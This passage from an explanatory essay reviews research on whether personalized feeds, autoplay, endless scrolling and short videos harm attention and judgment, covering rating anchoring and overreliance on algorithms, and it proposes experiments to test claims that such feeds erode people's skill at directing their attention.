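The policy brief suggests a way to study ranking further. It calls a feature addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. Researchers could randomly give people a more or less personalized feed and let both groups set time limits for the following week. If people with the more personalized feed watched more and chose looser limits than the other group, they would probably be watching more because they valued it. If they chose tighter limits despite watching more, the ranking would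 be making it harder for them to stop.

### Endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications

Suppose a notification makes the woman on the bus open a video app. Ranking selects the first video, and autoplay starts the next one before she has decided whether to watch it. With endless scrolling, she never reaches the bottom of a page, where she might have stopped. A platform could keep notifications, autoplay and endless scrolling while showing everyone the same videos, or remove them and still personalize the selection. But the recommender software may also choose which notifications to send, so these features aren't entirely separate from personalization.

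Changing the interface can affect viewing even when the ranking stays the same. Brennan Schaffner and colleagues, in *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (2024), had some of 76 American Netflix users turn autoplay off, and found that this reduced their daily viewing and session length. *Seeing Your Mindless Face* (2026) found that showing people their own live image interrupted absentminded viewing of short videos and helped them stop by choice, without blocking anything.

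Ranking and interface may also strengthen each other. In this invented example, the numbers are minutes a day that people watch beyond what they had planned:

| | Endless feed | Feed that pauses every 20 videos |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized videos | 40 | 20 |
| The same popular videos for everyone | 25 | 15 |

Compared with the bottom-right cell, personalization alone adds 5 minutes and endless scrolling alone adds 10, but together they add 25. The other 10 minutes come from the combination and shouldn't be attributed to either feature alone. Pauses would save 20 minutes in an experiment that tested only the top row, but 10 in one that tested only the bottom row.

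Meta's 2020 experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of ranking, because it changed only the feeds within the same apps. People used the apps less with the chronological feed, but that could be because they had trouble stopping on the algorithmic feed or because they found it more interesting.

### Short videos and poor concentration

Most research on attention concerns short videos. *Feeds, feelings, and focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of studies with a total of 98,299 participants. People who were more engaged with short videos tended to do worse on measures of cognition, with a correlation of −0.34. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, about 12 percent. The links were strongest for attention (−0.38) and for inhibitory control (−0.41), the ability to hold back an impulse.

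The figures for cognition come from only 14 of the 71 studies, all conducted in China, as Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2025) points out in Reason's *Study: Short-Form Video Isn't Rotting Your Brain*. The correlation depends on what researchers mean by engagement. It was −0.55 for emotional attachment to the apps and −0.37 for scores on addiction questionnaires, but only −0.20 for time spent watching.

Part of the link with addiction scores may come from the questions. Someone who says she can't stop watching is describing poor impulse control, so she is likely to score badly on other measures of it even if the videos had no effect on her. Nolan Brown argues that if videos damaged attention, the time people spent on them should matter more.

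That argument is reasonable, but people often misjudge how long they spend on their phones, which makes any link with time look weaker. If the true correlation with viewing time were −0.30 and people's reports correlated at 0.6 with their actual time, researchers would observe a correlation of only −0.18. How often people watch may also matter more than how long. *Association of Short-Form Video Use With Attention Control and Sleep Quality* found that medical students who watched short videos more often had poorer attention control, but it found no significant link with viewing time. Checking the phone often could disrupt concentration, but distractible people may also check their phones more.

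Most of the studies in the meta-analysis measured short-video use and health at a single point in time, so they can't show whether the use or the poorer cognitive and mental health came first. Dolan (2025), in *Large meta-analysis links TikTok and Instagram Reels to poorer cognitive and mental health*, adds that few of them accounted for people's general social media use. More recent research hasn't solved these problems. Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the endless scroll?*, reviewed 42 studies of people aged 25 or younger and rated the certainty of the evidence as low in 12 and very low in 30. None of the studies used logs of what people watched, and their thresholds for excessive use ranged from two to seven hours a day.

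The digital addiction experiment provides better evidence about cause. People paid to cut back scored 0.09 SD higher on an index of well-being, mostly because they reported concentrating better and being less distracted. But they knew they had cut back, which may have influenced their answers. They may also have concentrated better because their phones interrupted them less, with no change in their ability to concentrate.

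### Memory after ten minutes of TikTok

Laboratory experiments can measure attention directly. In *Short-Form Videos Degrade Our Capacity to Retain Intentions*, Chiossi, Haliburton and colleagues (2023) asked 60 people to decide whether strings of letters were real German words, and to remember to press a special key whenever they saw the German word for blue, purple or green. The key press tested prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something later, such as buying milk on the way home.

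After the first round, participants took a ten-minute break. They scrolled through their own TikTok or Twitter feed, watched a YouTube video they picked from a list of ten, or rested without a screen. In the TikTok group, accuracy on the color words fell from 80 percent to 49 percent after the break. The other groups showed no such drop, and all four remained equally good at recognizing real words.

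This effect is very large, but each group had only 15 people, and small studies that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate it. Assignment also wasn't fully random. The researchers put people either in the rest group or in the group for the app they already used most, so the TikTok group consisted of TikTok users. They may differ from Twitter users in ways that the researchers' questionnaires on social media addiction and absentminded phone use didn't detect.

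Personalization probably doesn't explain the result, since the Twitter group also scrolled through their own feeds. The speed of switching between videos is a more likely cause. In *Context-switching in short-form videos* (2025), Barton and Smyth divided 45 people into three groups: one could switch between short videos as often as they liked, one had limited switching, and one watched nothing. Prospective memory got worse with unlimited switching and improved with limited switching. *The Influence of Short-Video Usage on Prospective Memory* discusses one possible explanation, "attention residue", in which part of a person's attention stays on what she has just watched, leaving less for what she meant to do.

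In *Swiping Disrupts Switching* (2025), Luo, Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 72 Chinese students to spend half an hour watching short videos, watching a nature documentary or sitting quietly. The students then alternated between judging whether a number was odd or even and judging whether it was above or below five. A symbol showed which task to do for each number. An extra half second after the symbol helped the documentary and no-video groups prepare to switch tasks, but it didn't help the short-video group.

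Everyone in the short-video group swiped through the same 120 clips, so the effect can't depend on personalization. But the published statistics raise a doubt about the main result. The three groups contained different people, while the reported test has the form used when the same 24 people take part in every condition. A correct analysis might give a weaker result.

These experiments suggest that quickly switching between videos can briefly disrupt memory and preparation. They tested people immediately afterward, so they don't show whether the disruption lasts until the next day or becomes permanent after years of watching.

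### Media multitasking

Schuster and Lazar also base their argument about deskilling on older research into media multitasking, or using several media at once, such as texting while watching television. In *Cognitive control in media multitaskers* (2009), Eyal Ophir, Clifford Nass and Anthony Wagner surveyed 262 university students and compared those who multitasked unusually often with those who rarely did. In one test, students had to notice whether a red rectangle had turned while ignoring blue ones. Adding blue rectangles made the heavy multitaskers less accurate, but not the light multitaskers. The heavy multitaskers were also slower at switching between tasks, which surprised the researchers because these students switched so often in daily life.

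The comparison involved only about 40 students, and later studies have cast doubt on it. In *Cognitive control in media multitaskers: Two replication studies and a meta-analysis* (2017), Wisnu Wiradhany and Mark Nieuwenstein ran 14 tests with good chances of detecting the original effects. Only five showed significantly more distractibility among heavy multitaskers. They then combined 39 published results and found a weak association, which was no longer significant once they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects.

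Even a reliable association would not show which way the cause runs, because easily distracted people may be more likely to pick up a phone during a film. It would also be weak evidence about recommenders. A student who texts during a lecture is multitasking without using a recommender, and someone who watches TikTok for an hour and does nothing else would score very low on the questionnaire.

### Ratings that pull judgments toward them

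The evidence that recommendations influence judgment is stronger. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Dan Cosley and colleagues (2003) asked users of the film site MovieLens to re-rate films. The site showed some of them a "predicted" rating that the researchers had set above or below the user's original one. The new ratings tended to shift toward the prediction, whether or not it was accurate. But users were less satisfied with a system that manipulated its predictions, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong.

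Psychologists call this kind of influence anchoring: when people are unsure of a value, a number they have just seen pulls their estimate toward it. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) tested it by showing people a rating, supposedly from a recommender system, before they watched a television show. Some saw a low rating of 1.5 stars out of 5, and others saw a high rating of 4.5. Those who had seen the high rating rated the same show higher immediately after watching it. The effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they weren't just reacting to a number on the screen. In another experiment, with jokes, the shift grew steadily with the size of the error in the displayed rating.

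Anchoring could change how much someone enjoys a show or only how many stars she gives it. A later study by the same team suggests that it affects more than star ratings. People offered to pay more for digital songs with higher displayed ratings, even when the ratings were random and they had just heard part of the song.

Other people's ratings can have a similar effect. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor studied 101,281 comments on a news site and randomly gave some a single positive vote as soon as they appeared. The next reader was 32 percent more likely to vote for such a comment, and its final score was 25 percent higher on average. A single negative vote had no lasting effect, because later readers tended to correct it. Platforms can display vote counts however they order posts, so this effect comes from the interface and doesn't require a recommender.

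Anchoring also makes a system look more accurate than it is. Suppose a user would give a film 3 stars without seeing a prediction, but the system predicts 4 and this pulls her rating up to 3.3. The system records an error of 0.7 stars when the true error is 1. It then trains on the 3.3 rating and is slightly more likely to recommend similar films to her. This creates a feedback loop even if her taste never changes.

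Most feeds don't show predicted ratings, so these findings apply more directly to film sites and shops than to TikTok. Placing a post first in a feed does imply that it is worth seeing, but a user can easily judge a 20-second clip for herself. Anchoring is likely to matter more when quality is hard to judge, as with a mattress or a pension plan.

People may also follow a recommendation they could see was bad. In *Algorithm Overdependence* (2019), Sachin Banker and Salil Khetani report five experiments in which consumers often accepted an algorithm's recommendation of an inferior product. Suppose two fitness trackers cost the same, but one is more accurate and has a longer battery life. A shopper comparing them will pick the better one, but if an algorithm recommends the other, she may assume the recommendation is based on something she missed. Banker and Khetani attribute the effect to a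 belief that algorithms have more expertise.

That assumption has some basis, since recommendations often draw on more information than a shopper has. The experiments show that people defer to a recommendation while they can see it. Nobody retested the shoppers after months of relying on recommendations, so the experiments don't show whether deferring makes people worse at comparing products.

### Testing the deskilling argument

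Banker and Khetani's results give some support to the premise that people supervise automated systems too little. But Schuster and Lazar also claim that people check less carefully because a system usually works. To test this, researchers would have to give people good recommendations for several weeks, insert a few bad ones, and see whether they caught fewer of them than a group that had received mixed recommendations throughout.

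Limited evidence also supports the premise that attention depends on practice. *An 8-week 24-form Tai Chi intervention on cognition in Chinese college students* found that training improved sustained attention by about half a standard deviation among students who overused short videos, and that the benefit shrank after the training ended. But the test measured how quickly students responded to signals, which is a different ability from noticing that a friend sounds unhappy.

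No study has measured whether people who rely on recommenders get less practice at directing their attention over a whole day, or whether they become worse at it. The laboratory experiments don't answer these questions, because they found brief disruption after rapid switching, whereas the deskilling argument is that letting software choose causes a lasting loss of skill. A slow, well-selected feed could cause that loss without the brief disruption.

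A direct test would need a measure of skill at directing attention. Before the study, each participant could list what she wants to keep up with, such as her sister's health and a local housing plan. She would then get ten minutes with 100 unsorted messages, posts and articles, enough time to read about ten. One might be a cheerful message from a friend that mentions in passing that she isn't sleeping. Later, with no time pressure, the participant would go through all 100 and rate how much each deserved her attention. Her score would be:

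skill score = total value of the items she read ÷ total value of the best ten

If the items she read were worth 42 points and the best ten were worth 60, she would score 0.70. Independent judges could rate the items too, in case relying on the recommender had also changed what she considered important.

Researchers would then randomly assign participants to personalized or unpersonalized feeds, each with or without endless scrolling, and repeat the test with new items after a year. If scores fell only with endless scrolling, the interface would be the cause. If they fell with personalized feeds whether or not scrolling was endless, the deskilling argument would have its first direct support. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) shows how outsiders could change which items an app shows without changing the rest of the app. Its browser extension hid a small, random share of the videos that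 TikTok recommended to each participant, though only during a session of a 30-minute study.

Suitable participants would be hard to find, because most adults have used algorithmic feeds for years and may already have lost whatever skill they are going to lose. Researchers could recruit people who are new to these feeds, and separately test whether longtime users improve after a year without them. If researchers tested everyone before and after, and the two scores correlated at 0.7 within each group, they would need about 800 people per group to detect an effect of 0.1 SD, instead of the usual 1,600.
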